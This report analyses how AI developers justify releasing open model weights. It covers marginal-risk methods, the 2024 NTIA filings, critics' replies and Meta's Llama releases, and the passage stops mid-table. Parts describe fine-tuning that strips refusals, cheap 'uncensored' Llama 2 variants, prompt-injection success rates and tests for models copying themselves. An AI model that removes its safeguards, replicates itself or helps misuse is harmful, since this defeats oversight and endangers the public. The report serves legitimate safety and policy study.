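# How developers justify releasing AI model weights: the benefits and risks they claimed, and how critics judged the balance

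## What a justification for releasing model weights has to show

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let people use the model only through an app, a website or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests to the developer's servers). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, estimated that the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

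Releasing a capable model's weights makes it available to researchers, small companies and hospitals, but also to people who mean harm. Developers who release weights therefore often publish a net-benefit justification, an argument that the expected benefits of the release exceed its expected harms. Nobody has settled what such an argument must contain. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should open an advanced model, so one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

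### Weights, fine-tuning and the word "open"

Weights are numbers, and a large model has billions of them. When a person types a request, the software turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the predictions fit a huge body of examples. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets what that money produced.

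Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. It starts from the finished weights and shifts them somewhat, which is how a company adapts a general model to legal drafting or to a minority language. Developers use similar methods to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and this is why refusals are fragile: further training can undo what earlier training put in. A small number of harmful examples can be enough, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and an attacker can prompt the model itself to write them. Harmless datasets sometimes have the same effect by accident. (Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights itself.)

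People often call these models "open source", but most do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most downloadable models come without the training code and data, and some carry restrictive licences. Those licences are hard to enforce, and Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the terms forbade it.

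A developer who publishes a model's weights and withholds the rest accepts most of the misuse risk in exchange for part of the benefit. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs little besides the weights, but several of the benefits require more. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that weights are enough for much research on how a model works internally, but that researchers need the training data to study how biases pass from it into the model.

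### What a developer gives up at release

Nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep and share their copies. Nor can the developer fix a flaw in those copies. It can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, whereas the host of a closed model can fix the flaw for all users at once.

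Tse and colleagues call release one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This asymmetry supports the advice in the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) that developers should start with restricted access and publish weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm. Delaying release also means that some research and products never happen, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method for assessing risk does not account for this loss.

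Release also removes the system-level safeguards. The host of a closed model can filter what users type and what the model returns, watch for patterns of abuse, and ban accounts, but these safeguards run on the host's servers and don't come with the download. The only protections left are those in the weights, namely refusal training and the absence of any knowledge that the developer filtered out of the training data. Filtering looks sturdier. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which it resisted adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may reduce some useful abilities. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it.

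Residual risk, the risk that a developer judges to remain once its safeguards are in place, is therefore harder to estimate for an open-weight model. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove a model's refusals, but one competent team can do it and post the altered model for everyone else. Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires safeguards or blocks a release, should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. However, they add that the largest models need so much computing power to run and fine-tune that well-resourced actors account for most of the added danger at the frontier.

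### Marginal risk in six steps

All of this shows that open release carries a particular kind of risk, but not how much risk a given release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible. This added risk is called marginal risk. A language model that recites facts about a pathogen, for example, adds little risk if Wikipedia has the same facts. Kapoor and colleagues, a group led from Princeton and Stanford that also included staff of Meta and Hugging Face, proposed six steps for assessing a misuse risk.

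1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the way in which someone would carry it out, and who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state agency have very different means.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Fraudulent emails and attacks on infrastructure, for instance, are older than language models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, laws and the removal of illegal content by platforms.
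4. Collect evidence of marginal risk. Open models may merely duplicate an old danger, or create a new one that existing defences already handle, or create one that overwhelms them.
5. Judge how easily society can defend against whatever is new, allowing for defences that do not exist yet and for the help that AI may give to defenders.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including guesses about how fast models will improve.

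Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had automated tools, the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with open models, and defenders could run the same tools on systems they had better access to. They judged the marginal risk to be substantial for digitally altered sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a specific person, non-experts could then use the result on a laptop or phone, and victims had already suffered demonstrable harm. The cyber judgement dates from early 2024 and assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption needs to be checked for each new generation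 of models.

They also used the steps to grade seven earlier studies of the dangers of open models, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could still be right, but on their own they were not enough to demonstrate an increase in risk. Researchers disagreed so sharply partly because they had examined different steps under different assumptions.

The paper states that its method offers no way to weigh the added benefits of a release against the added risk. The method also covers only known risks. A developer could therefore complete all six steps correctly and still not have shown that the benefits of a release outweigh its risks.

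### How the baseline changes the verdict

Marginal risk is a difference, so its size depends on the baseline subtracted. In an invented example, a developer wants to release a model that scores 60 out of 100 on a test of hazardous skills. People with web search alone score 40, the best open-weight model already available scores 58, and the best closed model scores 65.

| Baseline | Score | Difference made by the new model | Conclusion the developer could draw |
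|---|---|---|---|
| People with web search | 40 | +20 | The model adds a great deal; hold it back |
| Best existing open-weight model | 58 | +2 | The model adds almost nothing; release it |
| Best closed model | 65 | −5 | More capable models are already in use; release it |

Every row in the table describes the same model, and every figure is correct. The developer can therefore reach either decision by choosing a row, without saying anything false.

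Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The first compares a model working alone with people using a search engine. An uplift study, in which one group does the task with the model and another without it, would better measure how much the model helps. The second is fair only if the tester has tried equally hard to bring out both models' dangerous skills. The third ignores the host's safeguards. Suppose that filters and account bans limit a malicious user of the closed model to the equivalent of 45 points (another invented figure). The new model, with its refusals trained away, would then add 15 points for that user, although the table puts it five points behind. Closed hosts' safeguards can also fail, which would shrink that difference, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is intrinsically safer.

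To judge only what a release changes, the right baseline to start from is probably the best model that attackers can already download. That baseline is a poor guide to how dangerous the technology has become, since a series of small increases in danger can add up to a large one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects it for that reason as the condition for new open-weight releases. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the leading developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that a fixed historical baseline is clear and consistent but could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Comparison with rivals also has a drawback. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the possibility that each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.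 *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, documents safety frameworks that already let a company relax its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

Developers do not consistently use the same baseline to assess marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models among the baselines in use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* adds that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify whether the baseline includes modern AI.

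The units used to state risk also matter. Twenty points on a test don't measure harm, and the same relative increase can be minor or severe depending on the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of a 5% rise in deaths, which is far worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks, and recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms.

### Five questions for any published case

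A reader who wants to judge a developer's justification can ask five things of it.

1. Which benefits does the developer count? Tse and colleagues group the usual ones as outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of power over AI. The useful detail is whether a claim concerns this particular model or openness in general.
2. Which risks does the developer count? Biological and cyber misuse get much of the attention in safety frameworks, while Kapoor and colleagues found some of the clearest harm in sexual imagery.
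3. Which baseline does the developer use, and does it stay the same from one risk to the next?
4. Which tests did the developer run? Ordinary question-and-answer testing gives only a lower bound on what a released model can do. Malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer plays the attacker and trains the refusals away or the dangerous skills up, comes closer to the worst case.
5. Does the developer show the weighing itself? A list of benefits beside a list of risks is not yet a comparison.

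The hardest thing to show is that the benefits outweigh the risks. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to settings where uncertainty is high and harms are hard to measure. Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh added risk against added benefit, but they don't say how much benefit justifies a given risk, and they expect different actors to reach different conclusions about the same model. They also cite Bengio and colleagues for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk, but Bengio and colleagues say this only of models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and they say it depends on the decision-maker's tolerance for risk.

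### Two precedents

Public arguments of this kind go back at least to 2019. That February, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because of concerns about deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) quotes this reason, then argues for release. OpenAI published larger versions in May, August and November, spacing them out to leave time for analyses of risk and benefit. In its post on the last release, it reported that survey respondents had rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public and 6.07 for the one before that. OpenAI said that this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. It was comparing the full model with the version just before it, and the increase over the earlier version was more than four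 times as large. OpenAI also disclosed that outside researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda, and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated the model and would publish his copy in defiance of the company, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to reproduce OpenAI's larger GPT-3 in the open. Its 2021 essay, *Why release a large language model*, called the release of such a model "net good for society". The group argued that some safety research requires direct access to a large model. It also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done the moment OpenAI published the paper, which showed well-funded actors how simple the method was,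 and it dismissed delay as security through obscurity. The group judged the risk of release against what others could soon build, and the essay reported no misuse tests. But the group said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might be capable of.

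## What developers told the US government in 2024 and 2026

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In section 4.6 he directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights, and to report back on their risks, their benefits and the right policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, took on the work. In February 2024 it published a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, and it accepted written answers until March 27.

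Every developer therefore faced the same questions in the same month, so their answers are easier to compare than the posts that companies publish with their own releases. NTIA asked what "open" should mean, how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, what the benefits are, and whether also publishing training data or code would change the balance. It also asked about testing and safeguards, legal and business problems, regulation, and how to plan while the technology keeps changing. In one sub-question, it asked how the risks compare with those of other software and information resources, which amounts to asking about marginal risk.

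The order concerned "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a general model that people can adapt to many tasks. It counted as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still qualify, because someone might easily train the refusals away. NTIA also invited comments on models outside this definition, and much of the evidence it received concerned them.

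NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* puts the number at 362 and summarises 31 of them, including those of IBM, Microsoft, EleutherAI and Stability AI. The organisation campaigns for openness and chose which comments to include, so its selection is not a representative sample of opinion. The list omits Anthropic and Mistral, but it also omits OpenAI, which did submit a comment, so a company's absence does not show that it submitted nothing.

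Meta (2024) and OpenAI (2024) responded from opposite commercial positions. Meta gave away its main language models, while OpenAI sold access to its own. Google, which submitted *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), did both. Hugging Face hosts other developers' models, so it has an obvious interest in keeping them legal to share.

| Filing | Benefits stressed | Risks conceded | Evidence offered | Rules or practices accepted |
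|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Growth, competition, security, research, US influence | Developers cannot patch or recall released weights | Research and products built on its models; testing of Llama 2 | Common standards, but no required benchmarks yet |
| Google | Innovation, competition, safety research, access in emerging markets | Six ways in which open release raises risk | Outside adaptations of its Gemma models; tests after hostile fine-tuning | Capability thresholds set with governments; liability near the end use |
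| OpenAI | Research on model internals, local use, customisation | Host's safeguards and monitoring disappear | Its own releases; a case of state-backed hackers | Catastrophic-risk assessments for the costliest models |
| Hugging Face | Research outside rich companies, scrutiny, privacy | People can adapt useful models for harassment or sexual imagery | Published research and past incidents | Standards for good practice; moderation by hosting sites |

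### Benefits, and how well the evidence fits them

The filings mostly agree about the benefits. Open weights let researchers study how a model works inside, let firms adapt it cheaply, and let a hospital or a bank run it without sending data to anyone else. According to the Open Source Initiative, EleutherAI stressed this privacy benefit for medicine, government benefits and personal finance, and added that open weights give more control over the model to the people closest to a particular use. Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models, put transparency and competition first. IBM cited safety, national competitiveness and democratisation. OpenAI's short list also said that companies publish weights for their own reasons, such as brand, recruiting, and getting outside developers to build on their technology, which the others did not mention.

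Meta made the longest case, but its evidence is uneven. It cited a Goldman Sachs forecast of AI's effect on US growth and a McKinsey estimate that foundation models may add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion to the world economy. Both figures combine open and closed models, so they can't show what publishing weights adds. Meta also listed six government uses of AI. Only one, a model that NASA and IBM built to map floods and wildfires, is an open foundation model. The National Institutes of Health example is a public set of 32,000 CT images, and the Pentagon example involves an open-source programming framework.

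Some of Meta's other examples fit the claim better because they show that access let outsiders improve AI. Researchers at the University of Maryland used OPT, a language model Meta published in 2022, to develop watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in machine-written text so that software can recognise it later. Outside researchers found ways to trick Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2 into remembering misinformation, and Meta says it made the next version more resistant. Meta also reported more than 800 applications for grants to build on Llama 2 for social purposes, including a Dana-Farber Cancer Institute project to match cancer patients with clinical trials. The applications are evidence of demand, but they don't yet show that the projects have helped patients.

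Google had released Gemma only in February 2024, so it had less history to draw on. Its best example was that outside developers had adapted Gemma to 15 Indian languages within about a month. Google also pointed to work that used older open models to reduce gender bias and to study how models represent ideas internally.

Meta and Hugging Face disagreed about sharing training data. Hugging Face considered releasing training and test datasets usually a net gain for safety, because it helps people find a model's flaws. Meta thought that sharing the data could expose personal information, opposed any duty to give third parties access to it, and wanted developers to decide separately how open each component should be. Research on bias needs that data, so Meta was claiming the benefit of outside scrutiny while reserving the right to withhold some of what outside researchers need.

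### What the developers conceded about risk

Google conceded the most. It described six ways in which open release makes a model riskier than keeping it closed. Three were the irreversibility of release, the difficulty of preventing malicious fine-tuning, and the loss of central controls. Google added three more:

1. A compromised or flawed open model can pass its problems on to every organisation that builds on it.
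2. Dangerous abilities may emerge only after people use the model widely, by which time someone may have released it on the mistaken premise that its marginal risk was small.
3. Developers may each neglect what their release adds to the total, including what happens when people chain several models together.

The last two points concern marginal risk, the test that several other filings urged the government to use. A developer can compare its model honestly with what already exists and still be wrong, either because it underestimated the model or because many small increases in risk had added up. Google still accepted the test, and told NTIA to ignore the danger that someone might use a language model as a search engine, since bad actors have had search engines for decades. It also wanted longer observation and staged release for new classes of model.

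Meta conceded that a developer cannot patch an open model like ordinary software, and that a skilled developer with access to the code may remove its guardrails. It said it knew of no technical way to regain control of released weights that a determined and well-resourced actor could not overcome. But when NTIA asked which risks of openness were the most severe, Meta put first the risk that the United States would restrict open models while other countries kept developing them.

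Meta's main argument on risk was that closed models are not inherently safer. Weights can leak, staff can steal them, and attackers can get past the safeguards on an API. If a closed model leaks, only its developer knows enough to limit the damage. Meta also argued that similar open models will exist in any case. It concluded that the government should look at how responsibly companies deploy all models rather than whether they publish weights. The premises are reasonable, but they don't fully support the conclusion. Publishing weights guarantees that they are available to everyone, while a leak is only a possibility. Companies like Meta are also part of the reason similar open models will soon exist.

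As evidence for keeping weights closed, OpenAI cited a case in which it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyber operations. With downloaded weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not have monitored them. The example shows that a host can detect and stop some misuse, but not how much harm this prevented, since the hackers may have moved to other tools.

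The same episode weakens Hugging Face's claim to NTIA that state actors do not need open-weight models because they would probably prefer to build their own capabilities. At least some of these actors were using an American company's models when OpenAI caught them.

Hugging Face was more careful about when open weights are riskier than an API. It named three conditions that would have to hold on top of the ordinary ones for misuse: the attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the API does not offer, automatic filters can easily recognise the harmful content, and the API's safeguards withstand basic evasion. The reasoning is that opening a model removes protection only where the closed version's protection worked. Losing a host's filter matters little for phishing emails that look like ordinary business mail, but much more for malware that the filter reliably recognises. Open weights therefore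 become riskier relative to an API as hosts improve their filters.

### Which models should stay closed

Google judged that "the benefits of many open models still significantly outweigh the risks", while acknowledging signs of misuse of some current open models. It expected that some future models would have abilities, such as speeding up the development of hacking tools, that would justify a presumption against publishing their weights. Before publishing weights, developers of the most capable models might have to offer them through an API for an extended period without major safety incidents.

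Such a trial would show how people misuse a model while its safeguards are on, but it would show less about what attackers could do after training those safeguards away. Google tested for that separately. It said it had fine-tuned Gemma to maximise its tendency to do harmful things, then tested its ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to hack, and to copy itself and run without human help. Google used the results as an upper bound on the model's behaviour and found nothing of concern. However, Gemma came in sizes of 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, well below the tens of billions in the government's definition, so the tests support the release of Gemma but provide little evidence about the models that had prompted the consultation.

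Meta wrote that making weights, code and documentation available for "some models" is, on balance, a net good for society. It too had held models back. It gave only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, a voice generator that could help people impersonate others, and it did not open a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. But it described no level of ability at which it would stop favoring release. It preferred to decide case by case, arguing that fixed processes soon fall out of date, and it counted business needs among the factors. For Llama 2, it cited specific tests of whether the model could help produce weapons, and red-teaming by more than 350 people, who deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. It also entered Llama 2 in a public exercise at the DEF CON hacking convention, where more than 2,500 hackers probed models from several companies.

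Some organisations conceded less in their filings than either company. Databricks, a data and AI company that had just released an open model, said the benefits substantially outweigh the marginal risks even for frontier models, according to the Open Source Initiative. EleutherAI called restrictions costly and of comparatively little benefit. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned NTIA about generalised claims of risk, especially from AI companies that want protection from competitors. Microsoft, which sold access to OpenAI's models, was less emphatic, favouring a healthy open ecosystem and rules that address risks of concern while affecting research and innovation as little as possible.

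OpenAI gave no overall verdict and said that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open-weight and API releases. However, its new safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, implied a limit on releasing weights. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model rated "High" or "Critical" risk unless mitigations reduced the risk to "Medium". It acknowledged to NTIA that developers may be unable to rely on system-level safeguards after releasing a model's weights. A model that is safe enough to sell through an API could therefore be too dangerous to publish.

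OpenAI suggested that if a model posed severe risks, society might strengthen its defences before the weights were released, for example by giving operators of power grids or water systems early access to the model to fix weaknesses, or by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The developer could warn the relevant people and limit access in the meantime, much as security researchers keep quiet about a software flaw until the vendor has had time to fix it. For a biological threat, though, the necessary work may take far longer than a software fix, and much of it would be outside the developer's control.

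### The rules they were willing to accept

Almost every developer wanted better tests and common standards, but they disagreed about what should be compulsory. Meta thought it premature to require specific measurements or benchmarks, because experts did not yet agree on how to measure many risks and required tests could soon be obsolete. It asked NTIA to work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology on common threat models and evaluations, and it supported federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of rules. OpenAI thought developers should assess catastrophic risk in any model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whether or not they plan to publish it. It thought assessments of open models should also cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify them. It did not expect developers to assess cheaper models this way, because it thought those models were much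 less likely to be dangerous and testing could take up a large part of a small developer's budget.

Google asked for capability thresholds, including some beyond which developers should not publish weights, and said that laboratories should not set them alone. But it urged the Commerce Department to be cautious about restricting releases until definitions were more precise. It also objected to limits based on computing power, because small specialised models can be riskier in some fields than large general ones. That objection would also apply to OpenAI's proposal, which sets its threshold by cost. OpenAI's rule is simple to apply and spares small developers, but it would exempt a cheap model trained for a dangerous speciality.

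Google also wanted liability to fall on whoever is closest to the product's end use, since the original developer cannot see how others use its model. Databricks likewise wanted obligations to focus on companies that deploy models. This is sensible when a business builds a faulty medical chatbot on Gemma. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because the party closest to the end use may be a criminal running the model at home. Nobody else would then be liable for the harm, even if the developer had misjudged the release.

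### The critics' filings

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepted most of the benefits the developers listed. In his *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), written for himself rather than CNAS, he named research, customisation, and freedom from dependence on one supplier. He also noted that these benefits shrink when developers withhold their training data, and that few people can run the largest models on their own hardware.

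Withers rejected the comparison with open-source software, which Meta relied on heavily. Meta cited well-known security flaws such as Heartbleed, which it said the open-source community had found and fixed. Withers replied that outside review of ordinary software protects users from flaws that someone else might exploit, but the person running a powerful AI model can also use it to cause harm, which outside review does not prevent. People also cannot read a model's weights as they read code, so finding and repairing a specific fault is much harder. Meta itself admitted that developers cannot patch released models, which supports his argument.

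Withers also disputed Meta's argument that open models serve the national interest. Meta held that if American models became the standard abroad, they would spread American values and help the country keep its lead, and that others would fill the gap if the US government restricted open models. Withers answered that anyone can use published weights, including adversaries, and that countries with weaker models gain the most from them. The United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China to make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train the largest models, but those laboratories could now download such models already trained. Leading Chinese developers had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama to build models of similar quality.

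But he also thought that a rival that relies on American models may put less effort into its own. He suggested encouraging the spread of American models roughly level with China's or slightly ahead, and discouraging the release of the most advanced ones. That strategy needs an American lead, as he said, and someone able to measure it as it changes.

In its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, agreed that current systems probably did not pose catastrophic risks, a view close to OpenAI's and Google's. But it was concerned that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, rule out unexpected ones afterwards, or undo a release. If MIRI is right, Google's presumption against future dangerous models has a practical weakness, since developers can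 apply it only to models they recognise as dangerous.

### NTIA's conclusion, and the argument in 2026

NTIA's July 2024 report advised the government not to restrict the availability of weights for the time being, because there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It proposed that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and benefits, and act if the risks grew. Possible measures included limits on the release of weights.

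Most developers got the policy they wanted, but not for the reasons Meta or Databricks had given. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions, which is a weaker conclusion than that the benefits outweigh the risks. Its choice to wait also relied heavily on monitoring. Because release is irreversible, monitoring would have to catch dangerous abilities before the weights are published, when the developer usually knows far more about the model than the government does.

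In July 2026 the national-interest argument reappeared in the title of an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Withers's 2024 objection applies to any version of this argument. Because everyone can download the same weights, an advocate has to show that American companies gain more from a release than their rivals do.

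## Meta's case for Llama, 2023 to 2025

Meta's comment to NTIA was part of a longer public argument for publishing the weights of Llama, its family of language models. Meta has since moved on to a different family, Muse, whose weights it at first withheld. The case for Llama is still worth examining because Meta published tests that bear on several of its own claims.

### A research model that escaped

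Meta announced the first LLaMA in February 2023. *LlamaFactory* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning software, lists it in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) describes the licence as non-commercial. Meta offered the weights only to researchers it had approved, and said it wanted them to help make such models more robust and less prone to bias, toxic text and misinformation. Within days someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

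That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They accepted that outside experts can find flaws in open models and that openness can keep a few companies from dominating AI. But they complained that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" even though it should have expected the model to spread. They reported that LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, a request ChatGPT refused. They also asked how Meta had balanced the risk of a leak against its research goals, and whether it had any policy on which models to keep from the public.

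The comparison with ChatGPT is weaker evidence than the senators suggested, because ChatGPT was a finished product trained to refuse harmful requests, while LLaMA was a raw research model. The test shows that Meta had added few safeguards, but not how much LLaMA would help fraudsters do beyond what they already could. The senators themselves noted that criminals had misused ChatGPT for phishing and malware. Their question about policy was harder to answer. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

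### Llama 2 and "responsible release"

Six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta published Llama 2 for commercial as well as research use. The paper *Llama 2* (2023) defended the decision in a short passage on responsible release. It predicted that outside researchers, civil society and policymakers would find the model's risks and help build solutions. It also argued that open release spreads expertise, speeds up innovation, and spares small businesses the cost of training a model, which would let organisations of all sizes compete on more equal terms. But the licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a condition that affected only a few of its biggest rivals.

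The researchers conceded that nobody had fully solved toxic output, and that people might use a chatbot to look up information about bioterrorism or cybercrime. They wrote that there was more work to do, but that "this realization only deepens our commitment to open science and collaboration". They treated the remaining risk as a reason for release, because outsiders would help reduce it. This reasoning provides no way to identify a model that should stay closed, since a more dangerous model would need even more outside help.

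The tests mostly measured how well the model refused harmful requests. Raters scored answers to roughly 2,000 hostile prompts, and Llama 2's chat models broke the safety rules about as often as rival models or less often. For the 7-billion-parameter version, several rounds of further training cut the number of prompts that drew a forbidden answer from 1.8 to 0.45 per red-teamer per hour. In the weapons tests that Meta later cited to NTIA, the researchers called the findings "marginal" and said they had mitigated them, but did not say what they had compared the models with. Meta delayed a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently, so testing affected at least the timing of a release.

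An open-weight model's good refusal scores are little guide to how it will behave once someone alters it. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* that people published an "uncensored" version of the smallest Llama 2 model within two days of its release. They estimated that training the largest version cost Meta $3 million to $6 million in computing, while an uncensored variant of it cost its makers about $200.

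### What Zuckerberg promised developers, Meta and the world

On July 23, 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. In an accompanying letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg recalled that large technology companies had each developed closed versions of the Unix operating system until the open-source Linux overtook them. He expected AI to develop the same way, and predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from the following year.

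Zuckerberg said open weights would give developers customisation, privacy and independence from a single supplier, benefits already claimed in the NTIA filings. He added low running costs and a lasting standard. Most of these benefits follow directly from having the weights, but the claim about cost is less secure. Zuckerberg wrote that developers could run the 405-billion-parameter model on their own infrastructure for roughly half the price of closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. That was Meta's own estimate, and it mattered only to organisations that could run so large a model. Two weeks later OpenAI introduced a new version of GPT-4o that cost half as much for input and a third less for output. Competition from Llama may have contributed to that cut, which would mean that openness also helped people who never used Llama, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

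Zuckerberg said openly that releasing Llama served Meta's interests. Apple's rules had constrained Meta's apps for years, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Llama would attract good tools and specialised chips only if many other companies used it. He thought that giving away any one model would do Meta little harm, because competition was close and Meta did not sell access to its models. A year earlier, the senators had pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

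These were good reasons for Meta to publish weights, but they don't show that society gained, and they depended on Meta's circumstances. If Meta began to sell access to its models, or pulled far ahead of its competitors, the same reasoning would favor keeping them closed. The Linux comparison has a similar weakness. Many companies and volunteers write and maintain Linux, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. Outsiders could keep and adapt their copies of Llama, but only Meta could train the next Llama, and it could stop at any time.

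Zuckerberg argued that open models would help the world by spreading the benefits of AI and keeping power from concentrating in a few companies. He gave no figures for either claim, and spent most of this part of the letter on safety. He wrote that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives, a stronger claim than Meta had made to NTIA four months earlier, when it said only that closed models were not inherently safer.

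### Harm that nobody intends

Zuckerberg divided the dangers of AI into unintentional and intentional harm. Unintentional harm occurs when a system hurts people without its operators intending it, for instance by giving bad health advice. He included in this category scenarios in which an AI copies itself or pursues a goal in a way that harms humanity, and he thought the category covered most of people's concerns. He argued that open models should be significantly safer in this respect because many people can examine them. He added that Llama, used with safety tools such as Meta's filter Llama Guard, would probably be safer and more secure than closed models.

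Meta's published test results give mixed support to its case for Llama. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers reported that the 405-billion-parameter model with Llama Guard was at least as safe as two unnamed competing systems in every language it supported. They used an internal benchmark, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison. They also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in text it is processing, such as an email. These attacks succeeded against the largest Llama 3 model 21.7% of the time. On average, Llama 3 was more susceptible than the closed models GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, but less susceptible than Mistral's open Mixtral models.

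When Llama Guard screened both requests and answers in English, it cut rule-breaking answers by 86% but roughly doubled the number of harmless requests that the system refused. It is a separate program, so anyone running Llama can leave it out. A careful company could probably have built a safe product with Llama and Meta's tools, but the published tests don't show that Llama was safer than closed models in general.

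### Two experiments on deliberate misuse

Intentional harm was harder for Zuckerberg to address, because outside scrutiny of a model does not stop people from deliberately misusing it. He argued that models learn from information already on the internet, so the starting question should be whether a model helps people do more harm than they could using what they can quickly find with a search engine.

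Gopal and colleagues had already addressed this argument. Their MIT-led study found that a version of Llama 2 without its refusals gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, though none ended up with a complete plan. They agreed that people could have found the information elsewhere, but they were concerned that a model saves non-experts the work of finding and understanding it, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. However, no group in the study used web search alone, so it could not measure how much the model added. Measuring that requires an uplift study, and Meta ran two for Llama 3.

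| | Cyberattack study | Chemical and biological study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 Meta employees: 31 experts in offensive security, 31 technical staff without that expertise | Teams of two, with either no formal training or some training and practical experience |
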